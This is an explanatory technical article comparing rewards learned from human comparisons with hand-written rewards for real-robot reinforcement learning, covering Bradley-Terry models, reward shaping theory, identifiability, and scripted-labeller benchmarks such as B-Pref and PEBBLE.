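# Preference-based and hand-engineered rewards for real robot learning

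## How a robot is told what to achieve, and what it means for one reward to be better

A robot that learns by trial and error needs a reward, a number that scores its behaviour so that the learning program can favour what scored well. Engineers usually write the reward as a formula. Since about 2011, researchers have developed an alternative in which people pick the better of two robot behaviours, and a model learns to predict their choices and supplies the reward in place of the formula. Advocates say learned rewards do better than hand-engineered ones on physical robots. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "better" means. Researchers measure it in such different ways that two studies can reach opposite conclusions without either being wrong.

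The general method is reinforcement learning. Many times a second the robot reads its sensors, and a program called the policy, usually a neural network, turns the readings into motor commands. After each such step the robot receives a reward. One run from start to stop is an attempt, and the rewards of an attempt add up to its return. Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025), in *DAPPER*, a method for teaching four-legged robots to walk from people's choices, use the standard definition, in which later rewards count for less:

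$$\text{return} = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With the discount γ set to 0.99, a reward one hundred steps ahead counts for about 37% of an immediate one. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy over repeated attempts to raise the expected return. The reward is its only source of information about the goal, so anything the engineer cares about but leaves out of the reward has no influence on what the robot learns.

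### Four ways to specify a smooth walk

A four-legged robot might be required to walk forward smoothly at one metre per second. Speed is easy to measure. Smoothness is a style goal, which means it concerns how the robot does the task rather than whether it does it. The ways of specifying a task differ mostly in how they handle style goals.

An engineer's usual answer is a shaped reward, which gives credit for partial progress, or penalises bad motion, at every step. *MAPL* (2026), a preference-learning method for four-legged walking, treats three criteria as enough to describe good walking on varied ground: keeping to the commanded velocity, staying upright and moving smoothly. A written reward with one term for each might be

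reward = speed − *a* × tilt − *b* × jerkiness,

where speed counts up to the commanded metre per second and the engineer picks the weights *a* and *b*. The weights are where the trouble starts. Suppose the robot can walk at full speed with no tilt and a jerkiness of 0.5. With *b* = 1, each step of walking earns 0.5, standing still earns nothing, and the robot learns to walk. With *b* = 3, walking earns −0.5 and the best policy is to stand still, perfectly smoothly.

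Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, list four difficulties in reward design. One is unknown trade-offs of this kind. Another is that the robot may be able to collect reward without doing the job, as when a vacuum cleaner covers up dirt so that its camera no longer detects any. A third is that the same number has to define the goal and guide the robot towards it, and a fourth is that some events are so bad that no finite penalty seems large enough. For walking robots, Kadokawa and colleagues say that a good reward often needs many auxiliary terms and an expert to tune them.

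A sparse reward removes most of the weights. For example, the robot gets 1 if it crosses a line five metres away within ten seconds, and 0 otherwise. On hardware, something has to detect whether it crossed. One option is a success detector, a classifier trained on labelled images to tell a finished task from an unfinished one. The drawback of a sparse reward is that it gives a weak signal. An untrained policy makes the legs twitch, so every attempt scores 0 and the algorithm has no basis for favouring one attempt over another. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, object to success labels for robot arms on similar grounds, arguing that they put a heavy burden on the learning algorithm and make it hard to include requirements beyond finishing the task. Labellers could refuse to mark a jerky crossing as a success, but successes would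 then be even rarer.

A person can also show the robot what to do by recording a demonstration of the task, often while steering the robot. A program can copy the recording directly (imitation learning), or it can infer a reward under which the recorded behaviour would have been the best choice and train on that reward (inverse reinforcement learning). Four-legged robots are hard to demonstrate with, partly because an operator can steer the body with a joystick but can hardly control a dozen leg joints at once. A reward for moving like a recorded animal, one form of motion-imitation reward, removes the need for a joystick. People also may not want a robot to behave as they do. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) cites research in which people wanted a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they had driven themselves.

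Comparisons require the least from the person. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag noted this advantage in 2011 in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*. The expert doesn't need to know how to solve the task or be able to perform it, and only has to judge which of two behaviours comes closer to the goal. Someone who could not define jerkiness, or weigh it against speed, can still watch two gaits and choose the smoother one.

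Success detectors and demonstrations are alternatives to both shaped rewards and comparisons. Even if comparisons beat a shaped reward in a trial, a few hundred labelled images or an afternoon of steering the robot might still have beaten both. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) combine demonstrations with comparisons, because good demonstrations are hard to get and comparisons are slow to yield a reward.

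### Learning a reward from comparisons

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the loop that much later work follows. The loop starts with a policy that can't do anything useful. A real or simulated robot moves under that policy, and a program cuts the recordings into clips of one or two seconds and pairs them. A person watches each pair and says which clip is better, that they are tied, or that it is impossible to tell. The program discards the "can't tell" answers. A neural network, called the reward model, then learns to assign a number to each step of a clip so that the clips people preferred tend to have higher totals. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the policy on those numbers just as it would on an engineer's formula. The person then compares new clips from the improved policy, and the process repeats.

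Collecting new comparisons throughout training is essential. Early clips of the walking robot show falls and twitches, and a reward model trained only on those may learn that being upright is better than having fallen, but nothing about gait. Once the robot can stand, the policy is optimizing a reward that no one has checked on standing robots. Christiano and colleagues found that training only on comparisons collected at the start of learning could lead to bizarre behaviour.

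To connect totals with people's answers, the loop uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons. If the reward model gives clip 1 a total of R₁ and clip 2 a total of R₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}$$

If the totals are 2.0 and 1.0, then e² is about 7.39 and e¹ is about 2.72, so the probability is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings use the same idea, since the difference between two players' Elo scores estimates the chance that one beats the other.

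Training means adjusting the reward model until its predictions fit the answers. The measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss, summed over all comparisons:

$$L = -\sum \big[\, y \log P(1 \succ 2) + (1-y) \log P(2 \succ 1) \,\big]$$

Here *y* is 1 if the person chose clip 1, 0 if they chose clip 2, and one half for a tie. In the worked case, choosing clip 1 adds −log 0.73, about 0.31, to the loss, and choosing clip 2 adds −log 0.27, about 1.31. Choosing clip 2 also produces a correction to the two totals that is nearly three times as large, because the correction is proportional to the gap between the prediction and *y* (0.73 rather than 0.27). A tie moves the totals closer together.

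The formula depends only on the difference between the totals. Clips that total 102 and 101 give the same probability of 0.73, so adding a constant to the reward doesn't change it, as Bıyık and colleagues note for their closely related model. Comparisons can therefore show which of two gaits is better, but on their own they can't show whether either is good enough, because one clip can be preferred even when the robot stumbles in both.

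The formula also implies that people almost never err when the gap is wide. But Christiano and colleagues reasoned that people make mistakes at some constant rate however obvious the answer, so they assumed that one answer in ten is random. This assumption lowers the 0.73 to 0.71 and caps predictions at 0.95.

One answer carries at most one bit of information, according to Bıyık and colleagues. In the simulated robot tasks of the 2017 study, a clip spanned 15 to 60 steps, so the model has to infer from many answers which moments people liked and which they merely tolerated. Some pairs yield no information, because, as Kadokawa and colleagues observe, a person can see that two equally bad gaits differ and still have no preference between them. *DAPPER* uses a second network to select pairs that people can probably judge.

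Torne and colleagues raise a different problem, which is that "which is better?" has no clear answer when one clip is faster and the other safer. They instead let people compare clips along named dimensions such as speed or carefulness. The same problem arises with the smooth walk. The engineer had to settle the trade-off with the weight *b*, and now the person comparing clips has to settle it for every pair, perhaps differently each time.

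### From swarm robots to deep networks

Akrour and colleagues developed their 2011 method for swarm robotics, which uses large groups of small, cheap machines. Simulating a swarm takes a lot of computation, and robots of the same design differ because of manufacturing tolerances, so the researchers wanted a method that needed no simulator. The robot demonstrated a policy, and an expert ranked it against earlier ones. A program learned from the rankings to estimate a policy's return, and the robot used that estimate to search for the next policy to demonstrate. The researchers estimated that an expert could supply a few dozen to a couple of hundred rankings. A follow-up, *APRIL* (2012), chose which behaviours to show the expert so that fewer rankings were needed. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues proposed a similar approach in *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (2012), arguing that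 numerical feedback is often unavailable, or that people make it up to suit the algorithm.

A physical test soon followed in 2013, when Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag's *On-board Robot Interactive Training* had an e-puck, a wheeled robot a few centimetres across, learn to drive up to a stationary robot with its lights on. The expert triggered the e-puck's front sensors to signal "better than the best so far" or its rear sensors to signal "worse", then put it back at the start. In all five runs, the e-puck had learned to reach its target after five answers. In one run, a wrong answer from the expert set the policy back, but it recovered one answer later. The task was easy, however, and the researchers had reduced it by hand to sixteen situations and five manoeuvres.

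That sort of preparation does not scale to a walking robot. The 2017 study's contribution was to remove it by having a deep network learn the reward for simulated bodies with dozens of degrees of freedom. Earlier work had asked people to judge whole attempts, but this study used short clips. Christiano and colleagues estimated that clips let them gather about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human time. But the policies now needed so much practice that the work came to depend on simulators, although the idea had begun as a way to do without them.

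### Why attempts on hardware are scarce

*DAPPER* trains each policy on 128 simulated robots at once, for 128 steps per attempt, through 300 rounds of learning, which comes to about 4.9 million steps. A person then answers ten questions, and a new policy starts from scratch. At fifty steps a second, a single physical robot would have to walk for more than 27 hours to complete the steps that precede each batch of ten answers. The person would take less than a minute to give those answers, at the three to five seconds apiece that Christiano and colleagues recorded.

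Engineers therefore often train the policy in a simulator, which can run many copies at once and breaks nothing, and then load the finished policy onto the machine. Kadokawa and colleagues used this approach, called simulation-to-real transfer, for their walking robot. The result depends on how closely the simulator matches the machine. Learning on the hardware avoids the mismatch, but it causes wear and falls, and someone has to reset the robot. Attempts are also hard to repeat. Akrour and colleagues found with the e-puck that a robot hardly ever traces the same path twice, even from a fixed starting point. Torne and colleagues judge that PPO, an algorithm popular in simulation, needs too many attempts for physical robots, and they use methods that can learn from old recordings.

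Where the training happens also affects what a written reward can contain. A simulator supplies the robot's true speed and tilt at every step. A physical robot has to estimate them from its sensors, and for a task such as folding a pair of shorts, no ordinary sensor measures how neat the fold is. In 2011 Akrour and colleagues had to rule out even the distance to a target as an input, because nothing supplied it without a simulator. Testing in simulation therefore probably makes written rewards look better than they would on a physical robot. It also makes comparisons look better, because clips take almost no effort to produce in simulation, while on hardware every clip uses up robot time.

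The phrase "on a real robot" can mean several things. People may have compared clips of the physical robot, the policy may have trained on it, or the robot may only have run a policy that was already trained. If the comparisons and the training both took place in simulation, a successful walk on hardware is evidence that the policy transfers, but only weak evidence that people can teach a physical robot by comparing its attempts.

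### Four yardsticks

Suppose two policies are trained for the walking robot, one with a shaped reward and one from comparisons. The comparison-trained policy could easily earn a lower return under the shaped reward, yet cross the line just as often and look better to nearly everyone who watches it. It could also have taken either more or fewer hours of human work. Each of these four measures is a reasonable way to define "better".

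Return under the written reward is the easiest measure to obtain. Researchers can even replace people with a scripted labeller, a program that answers each comparison by choosing the clip that the written reward scores higher. Wirth and colleagues found that, outside a handful of applications, nearly all the early methods had been tested only on toy problems, with preferences derived from numerical returns in this way. Such tests can show that a reward model recovers a known goal from few answers, but they are poor evidence on whether comparisons work better than formulas, because the formula supplies the answers. A learned reward may guide learning better than the formula does, but these tests cannot show that the formula was the wrong goal. Written rewards also include quantities that people cannot see. Standard simulated walking tasks penalise large motor torques, and Christiano and colleagues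 deleted that penalty because torque is invisible in a video. On a physical robot, high torque heats and wears the motors, so the owner may care a great deal about it.

Task success and speed are measures that don't favour any particular source of reward. They can be measured by counting how many of twenty attempts cross the line and timing each one. For a robot that sorts parcels, this may be all that matters. But a robot that stamps across the line scores as well as one that walks smoothly at the same speed, and if walking smoothly is slightly slower, the smoother robot scores worse.

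Human judgement of the finished behaviour is the most direct way to measure smoothness as people mean it. When Palan and colleagues asked users to rate robots, the users judged a robot that had learned from both demonstrations and comparisons to be more successful at learning what they wanted than one that had learned by inverse reinforcement learning. Such ratings are biased towards policies trained on comparisons, because the training uses much the same judgement that the test measures. Scoring by the written return has the opposite bias. Using judges who did not supply the comparisons helps, but they may prefer a different gait from the people who did. *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning* (2025) starts from the premise that users will want a robot to move differently depending on their age, their ease around robots and the task.

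The human hours needed are hard to count. According to the same 2025 work, learning from comparisons alone usually takes hundreds or thousands of answers, enough to tire a user. At four seconds each, a thousand answers take only a little over an hour. But if every comparison needs a fresh attempt on hardware, and each attempt with its reset takes thirty seconds, a thousand comparisons take more than eight hours. These hours have to be compared with the time an engineer spends adjusting weights. That work needs an expert, whereas a person with no training in robotics can often answer comparisons. An engineer who watches a gait, dislikes it, raises *b* and trains again is also comparing behaviours, but does so far fewer times and can change the formula directly in response.

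## What theory says about written rewards and comparisons

Wirth and colleagues presented comparisons as a way to avoid arbitrary reward values, shaping terms and trade-offs fixed in advance. Researchers can test part of that claim without a robot, by proving which additions to a reward leave the best policy unchanged and which differences between two rewards no number of comparisons would reveal.

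### Shaping terms that cannot change the best policy

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that an engineer can add one kind of guidance to any reward without changing which policy is best. The engineer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which says roughly how promising the state is. A step from *s* to *s′* then earns an extra

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

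where γ is the discount. Over an attempt of *T* steps, each potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so nearly everything cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F_t = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The policy doesn't affect the starting state *s*₀, and the usual definition gives any state that ends the attempt a potential of zero. Every policy's return from a given start therefore shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of the policies doesn't change.

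*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) works through a small undiscounted case in which a bicycle passes through four positions in a row and then reaches a goal. Each move between positions earns −1 and the final move earns 100, so riding straight from the first position earns 97. If each forward move between positions also earns a bonus of 3, it earns 2 in total, while a move back still earns −1. A bicycle that shuttles between two positions then gains 1 per round trip for as long as it keeps going. After 107 round trips, it has earned more than the 106 it would get by riding straight to the goal.

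Setting the potentials of the four positions to 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal's to 9, fixes the fault. A move back now loses the 3 that a move forward gained, so a round trip has a total reward of −2, as it did without the bonus. Every route from the first position to the goal earns a total bonus of exactly 9. (The goal's potential need not be zero here, because there is no discount and the ride can end in only one way.) The same fault occurred in a 1998 experiment, quoted by Klassen, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The bicycle drove in circles around the start, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

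Most shaping terms in robotics do not have the protected, potential-based form. They typically reward the robot at every step for being upright, whereas a potential-based term would reward it only for becoming more upright. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) compared the two forms on a simulated running humanoid, using the same three terms for torso orientation, body height and leg posture. The engineers had picked 0.60 m as a sensible body height. The robot ran at 0.596 m with the direct form and 0.639 m with the potential-based form, so the direct term had pulled the gait towards the hand-picked height. Heavily weighting the direct reward for an upright torso also worsened the running, which naturally involves leaning and swaying.

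The potential form sped up learning only slightly. Its advantage was that results held up when the researchers varied each weight from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. But discounting inside the shaping term made learning unstable, so even these researchers set γ to 1 there and gave up the theorem's strict guarantee.

According to *Reward Shaping*, Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse, that under an assumption about the environment's dynamics, potential terms are the only additions that preserve the best policies. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that a wider set of additions preserves them in a single known environment. However, checking that a term belongs to this wider set requires knowing which actions are best, which is what the robot is being trained to learn.

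The theorem is less useful for style goals. It separates guidance from the goal, and a penalty on jerkiness is part of the goal, because the engineer adds it to change which policy is best. If the penalty were rewritten as a potential, it would no longer make a smooth gait better than a rough one. The theorem also doesn't help the engineer choose the weight *b* on jerkiness.

### What equal-length clips leave open

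Comparisons between equally long clips can't determine whether a constant has been added to every step of the reward, because the constant cancels out of the Bradley–Terry formula. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, point out that this matters whenever attempts can differ in length. For example, a robot that loses 1 per step until it reaches a goal should hurry, but if adding 2 to every step makes it gain 1 instead, it should avoid reaching the goal at all.

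The same thing can happen to the walking robot. Suppose an attempt ends when the robot crosses the line, falls, or reaches ten seconds (500 steps). A reward model gives −0.2 to each step of steady walking and −1 to each step of toppling. One policy crosses the line in 250 steps, another paces short of the line until time runs out, and a third makes the robot fall within 25 steps. Their undiscounted returns depend on the constant as follows.

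| Added to every step | Fall at once | Walk across | Pace until time runs out | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −25 | −50 | −100 | Fall |
| 0.15 | −21.25 | −12.5 | −25 | Walk across |
| 1 | 0 | 200 | 400 | Pace |

All three versions of the reward predict the same answer for every pair of equal-length clips. Walking across is best only when the constant is between about 0.11 and 0.2, and training on the comparisons doesn't favor constants in that range. Scoring the pacing lower would only raise the constant at which pacing becomes best.

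A common fix is to make every attempt the same length. If the attempt continues after a fall, and each step on the floor scores −1, falling at once scores −500 instead of −25. Knox and colleagues suspect that this gap is part of why researchers so often impose fixed lengths. In their own grid-world tasks with attempts of varying length, learning from summed rewards failed badly until they added a workaround. A hand-written formula has the same constant, but the engineer can see it and set it. The humanoid reward of Jeon and colleagues, for example, subtracts 100 when an attempt ends in a fall or collision.

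Comparing clips of different lengths would also close the gap in principle. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons of fragments of every length determine the reward of every possible transition, given unlimited answers whose errors follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. The result depends on those errors. Suppose a robot can walk around a ditch, for a reward of 0, or try to jump it and succeed half the time. If a fall is worth −10 and a clean jump 11, jumping earns 0.5 on average. If a clean jump is worth only 9, jumping earns −0.5 on average and the robot should walk around. A judge who never errs gives the same answers in both cases, preferring the clean jump to the detour and the detour to the fall. Only a judge who errs more often on close pairs reveals how large the differences are. Real people's errors need not follow the formula, so the sizes of learned rewards depend partly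 on an assumption about human mistakes.

By the same mathematics, comparisons are better than demonstrations for simulation-to-real transfer. Demonstrations reveal at most the average reward over an action's possible outcomes, and Skalse and colleagues show that a reward inferred from them can be almost arbitrary wherever the physical dynamics differ from the simulator's. Comparisons use clips that show the outcomes themselves, which removes that ambiguity, but they still don't determine the reward for events that the simulator never produces.

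### The information in one answer

Each answer to a comparison provides at most one bit of information, enough to halve a list of equally likely candidates. Suppose a good gait requires setting the stiffness of each of twelve leg joints to one of 32 levels. Identifying the right combination takes 60 bits, so it needs at least 60 answers, even if every answer is correct and every question splits the remaining candidates evenly. A person who picks the better clip 73% of the time supplies at most about 0.16 bits per answer, which raises the minimum to about 380. If two gaits are so alike that the person is right only 55% of the time, a single bit takes about 140 answers. Comparisons can therefore rule out bad gaits with few answers, but the last refinements require many more. A written reward avoids this problem for anything a sensor can measure, because it returns an exact number at every step.

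The limit applies to what people contribute, and an engineer can supply the rest of a reward model's structure. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) asked each of fifteen drivers 100 questions about a simulated car. The answers mainly had to set the weights of four hand-written features: lane keeping, speed, heading and distance from another car. Adding one feature learned by a neural network improved predictions for all but one driver, by 2% to 21%. The 100 answers achieved as much as they did largely because someone had already done much of the reward engineering.

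Choosing the most informative question also has limits. In the same driving task, this rule produced a choice between a car that repeatedly crashed into another and a car that left the road and reversed. Katz and colleagues used realistic pairs instead. Asking people to rank several clips would yield more information per question, but Wirth and colleagues doubted whether people could supply the extra information reliably.

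### What people can see, and what they judge

Collecting more answers does not show how to weight a quantity that the person cannot perceive on video, such as torque, heat or energy use. Jeon and colleagues' humanoid reward penalises motor torque, torque close to the motors' limits and abrupt changes in the commands. If torque has no effect on the answers, a reward that penalises it heavily fits them as well as one that ignores it. Sometimes torque accompanies something visible, such as stamping, and then people may penalise it indirectly. Otherwise an engineer has to show the readings beside the video or keep a written penalty in the reward.

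There is also a dispute about what people judge when they can see everything relevant. The standard method assumes that they add up the reward inside each clip. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge how far the behaviour departs from good decisions, a quantity called regret. Write V\*(*s*) for the best return obtainable from state *s*. In a task without chance events,

$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big[\text{reward in the clip} + V^*(\text{end})\big]$$

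Suppose a robot is five steps from its goal and loses 1 point per step. In one clip, it takes two steps towards the goal, which earns −2 and leaves it three steps away, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. In another, it takes two steps in the wrong direction, which also earns −2 but leaves it seven steps away, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The summed rewards are equal, so a model based on them predicts that people's answers will split evenly. Using regret in the Bradley–Terry formula instead predicts that 98% of answers will favour the clip where the robot approaches the goal, which seems much closer to what people would say.

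Knox and colleagues tested the two models on 1,812 answers from 50 people who compared paths of a delivery van on a grid. The average misfit was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed reward, against 0.69 for guessing. Regret's advantage is real but modest, and the researchers had taught participants the game's scoring rules. With enough answers, both models led to nearly optimal policies. Regret also has a formal advantage, because unlimited answers based on it identify the best policies. The best decisions always have zero regret, so they come top of any complete ranking. The undetermined constant does not affect this result, because a shift that changed the best policy would also change the predicted answers.

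The weak point of the regret model is that people would have to understand the environment's dynamics to estimate regret. *SP3O* (2026) raises this objection and proposes an intermediate model. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, assume that people judge a clip by its reward plus the reward they expect to follow, whether or not their expectations are right. The need to understand dynamics is a serious concern for legged robots, since few viewers can tell whether a slight lean is the start of a fall or part of an efficient turn.

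The dispute may matter less for the finished policy than it seems. In a deterministic task, the negative of regret is the sum, over the steps of a clip, of *r* + V\*(*s′*) − V\*(*s*), where *r* is the true reward. With no discount, this is the true reward plus a shaping term whose potential is V\*. By the 1999 theorem, a reward model fitted to this quantity instead of the true reward therefore keeps the same best policy, and Klassen notes that this potential would make learning easy. In the ideal case, people who judge by regret supply the well-shaped reward that engineers struggle to write. But the added constant is still undetermined, and people's estimates of V\* will contain errors.

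People's judgements also depend on how researchers ask for them. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) moved participants towards either the summed-reward or the regret model by displaying the relevant quantity beside each clip or by teaching them to calculate it. When participants trained on one grid game and then judged another, only the training in summed reward carried over. The researchers suspect that fatigue explains why the training in regret did not.

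### Rewards that predict the answers and still fail

A reward model that predicts people's choices well can still produce a useless policy. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for three simulated arm tasks, each on 52,326 comparisons labelled by a script. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

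| Task | Correct predictions on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the clips showed the spoon approaching from in front of the face. The reward model learned to favour spoons that were further along in that direction rather than closer to the mouth. The two measures agree until the spoon reaches the mouth, but beyond it the learned reward keeps rising, and the trained robot moved the spoon towards and even behind the person's head. The learned reward scored this policy above the one that fed the person properly, so the problem was in the reward, not the learning algorithm. Researchers call it causal confusion when a model relies on something that merely accompanies good behaviour. Errors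 in the answers, missing information about the scene and irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds all made it worse.

Tien and colleagues collected their comparisons before training the policy. In the loop Christiano and colleagues described, a person would eventually see the spoon behind the head and reject it, but a real robot would already have made the mistake by then.

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, try to prevent the confusion by adding a short reason to each answer, such as "the cube is larger". The reason can show which of the many differences between two clips mattered, which a one-bit answer can't do. A language model turns the reason into a direction in the space where the reward model represents clips. Training then makes the reward model explain the choice using the part of the representation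 along that direction. One version also pushes the rest of the representation toward scoring both clips equally.

In their simulated picking task, the larger cube was always red during training, and the researchers swapped the colours for testing. A reward model trained on this task alone ranked 54% of the new pairs correctly, and one that also trained on a second task reached 60%. Adding reasons to the two-task training raised this to 82%, and supplying reasons for only a quarter of the pairs still gave 78%. But in a four-task test of pulling a cube, plain comparisons scored 91% and comparisons with reasons scored 86%. Programs generated all the answers and reasons, so the experiment does not show how well the method works when people give vague reasons or misidentify their own.

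Written rewards fail in much the same way. The circling bicycle and the spoon behind the head both result from training that pushes behaviour to where the reward and the goal differ. An engineer can read a formula, find the faulty term, such as the bonus for circling, and change it. A reward learned by a neural network has no such term to edit, and high accuracy on held-out comparisons does not guarantee that it is sound. But someone who could not name the flaw in a formula can still reject the behaviour it causes.

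### Questions for experiment

If sensors can measure everything that matters and an engineer knows the trade-offs, then in theory comparisons can at best recover a goal the engineer could have written as a formula. They might still guide the robot better towards that goal, as the regret model suggests. Comparisons can improve the goal itself where people see a difference that the engineer cannot put into a formula, as with many style goals. Even then, the limits of comparisons favour a mixed reward, with written terms for torque, joint limits and the end of an attempt, and learned terms for how the movement looks.

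Whether that advantage is worth the effort depends on quantities that no theorem gives, including how often people err when comparing the gaits a robot actually produces and how closely an engineer's measure of jerkiness matches what people mean by smooth. If the match is close, adjusting *b* for a few minutes could achieve as much as collecting several hundred answers.

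## Simulated benchmarks in which the written reward is the answer key

Most experiments on comparison feedback cannot measure how often people err or what they mean by smooth, because no people take part. Instead, a scripted labeller answers every question by consulting a written reward, and the researchers grade the finished policy by its return under that same reward. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark that later studies often reuse, turn the grade into a ratio:

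$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{\text{average return after learning from comparisons}}{\text{average return after learning from the written reward}}$$

Suppose the formula for the smooth walk sets *b* to 1, and the best walk under that formula moves at full speed with a jerkiness of 0.5, earning 0.5 per step. People might prefer a gentler walk with a speed of 0.7 and a jerkiness of 0.3, which earns 0.4. The scripted labeller always picks the faster walk. A policy trained on people's answers would learn the gentler walk and score 0.8 of the maximum, as if it had failed to learn a fifth of the task.

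A score above 1 means only that comparisons led to a better solution to the problem the formula defines. The design is useful for the narrower purpose of finding out which of two learning methods needs fewer answers, because a script answers thousands of questions instantly and researchers can repeat each run ten times.

### Eight simulated robots and a backflip

In 2017 Christiano and colleagues ran this design with answers from people as well as from a script. They used eight simulated robots, ranging from a balancing pendulum to a four-legged "ant". For each robot they trained policies on the written reward, on 350, 700 and 1,400 scripted answers, and on 700 answers from people, and graded them all by the written reward. They removed the invisible torque penalty. They also penalized falls instead of following the usual rule of ending the attempt, because that rule would have given the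 policy a hint about the task that didn't come from the answers.

With 700 answers, the policies nearly matched those trained on the written reward, although training was less stable. With 1,400 scripted answers, they did slightly better than the policies trained on the written reward. A person's answer was usually between half as useful and just as useful as a scripted one. But each human result comes from a single run, while the others average five, and a single run can easily be lucky or unlucky when training is unstable. For two of the robots, one of the researchers gave the human answers.

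The raters also had little freedom to express their own preferences, because their instructions were close to a verbal description of the written reward. The simulated cheetah, for example, was to move right as fast as possible. For a reaching arm, staying at a medium distance from the target throughout the clip was better than being near it for part of the clip and far away for the rest. Raters were told to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip", which encouraged them to add up reward rather than judge what was likely to happen next. The experiment therefore tested whether people could apply a formula described to them, and mostly they could. That is encouraging for users who can't program, but it doesn't show that people notice something the formula leaves out.

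Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged hopper to flip backwards, land upright and repeat, without a written reward. They answered 900 comparisons in under an hour. With another 800 comparisons, they trained the cheetah to run on one leg. They thought it unclear how anyone would write a reward for such behaviour, but an engineer could probably have written a workable one for the flip, because a simulator measures how fast a body rotates and whether it lands upright. The paper contains no flip trained on a written reward, so it doesn't show what an engineer could have achieved in the same hour. Its evidence of success is a set of videos, with no score from independent judges.

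### Why a learned reward can beat the formula behind it

Answers generated from a formula can train a better policy than the formula itself. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this is because the learned reward was better shaped, giving credit to behaviour that usually comes before high reward.

In a hop, a robot might crouch, push off, rise and travel forward. A written reward for forward speed might give these four moments 0, 0, 1 and 3. A reward model that gives each moment 1 assigns the hop the same total of 4, so it predicts the same answers whenever a clip contains the whole hop. But it rewards the crouch immediately, so the robot no longer has to complete a hop by chance before it receives any credit. The model's reward minus the written reward is 1, 1, 0 and −2, which adds up to zero. A potential-based shaping term would have the same effect if its potential rose as the robot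 prepared to hop and fell back afterwards. Clips that start partway through a hop limit how freely the model can redistribute reward within it, because the two rewards give those clips different totals.

The same freedom can also do harm, because the answers don't force the model to credit the crouch rather than an irrelevant twitch that came with it. In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) treat this as the main weakness of existing methods. They trained a model on 500 comparisons of simulated robot arms, then trained policies to copy recorded clips. When they gave more weight to clips whose values from the model had a high total, the policies succeeded in 78% of attempts, averaged over ten tasks. Weighting each step by its own value instead lowered success to between 63% and 67%. Their recordings came from policies of differing skill, so a clip tended to be good or bad throughout,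 which favours judging clips as wholes.

On the ant task, people's answers produced better results than scripted ones, again apparently because they gave better guidance. The written reward included a bonus for staying upright. The raters' instructions made standing upright the first priority and speed only a tie-breaker, and Christiano and colleagues think this priority was more useful to the learning algorithm than the bonus. But they set that priority themselves when they wrote the instructions, and they report no test of a formula with a larger bonus. The result is therefore weak evidence for human judgement and somewhat better evidence that the original formula had poor weights.

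The study also tested having the script report each clip's total reward instead of naming the better clip. The rewards learned from these totals worked much less well on the robot tasks, even though an exact total contains far more information than a one-bit comparison. The researchers think this is probably because the totals varied greatly in size, which made them hard for a network to predict.

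### Scripted labellers that make mistakes

*PEBBLE* (2021) reduced the number of answers needed in two ways. Before anyone answers a question, the robot practises getting into as many different situations as it can, so the first clips show more than twitching. The program also keeps all its old experience and rescores it whenever the reward model changes, whereas the 2017 method learned only from recent attempts. Reusing old attempts would be especially useful on hardware, where each one takes robot time.

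Lee and colleagues then built scripted labellers with deliberate flaws. The "stochastic" labeller follows the Bradley–Terry formula and so errs mostly on close calls. The "mistake" labeller gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however obvious the right one is. The "myopic" labeller gives each step 10% less weight than the step after it, so a stumble twenty steps before the end of a clip counts 12% as much as one at the end. Another labeller skips questions when both clips are poor, and a fifth declares a tie when the clips' total rewards are close.

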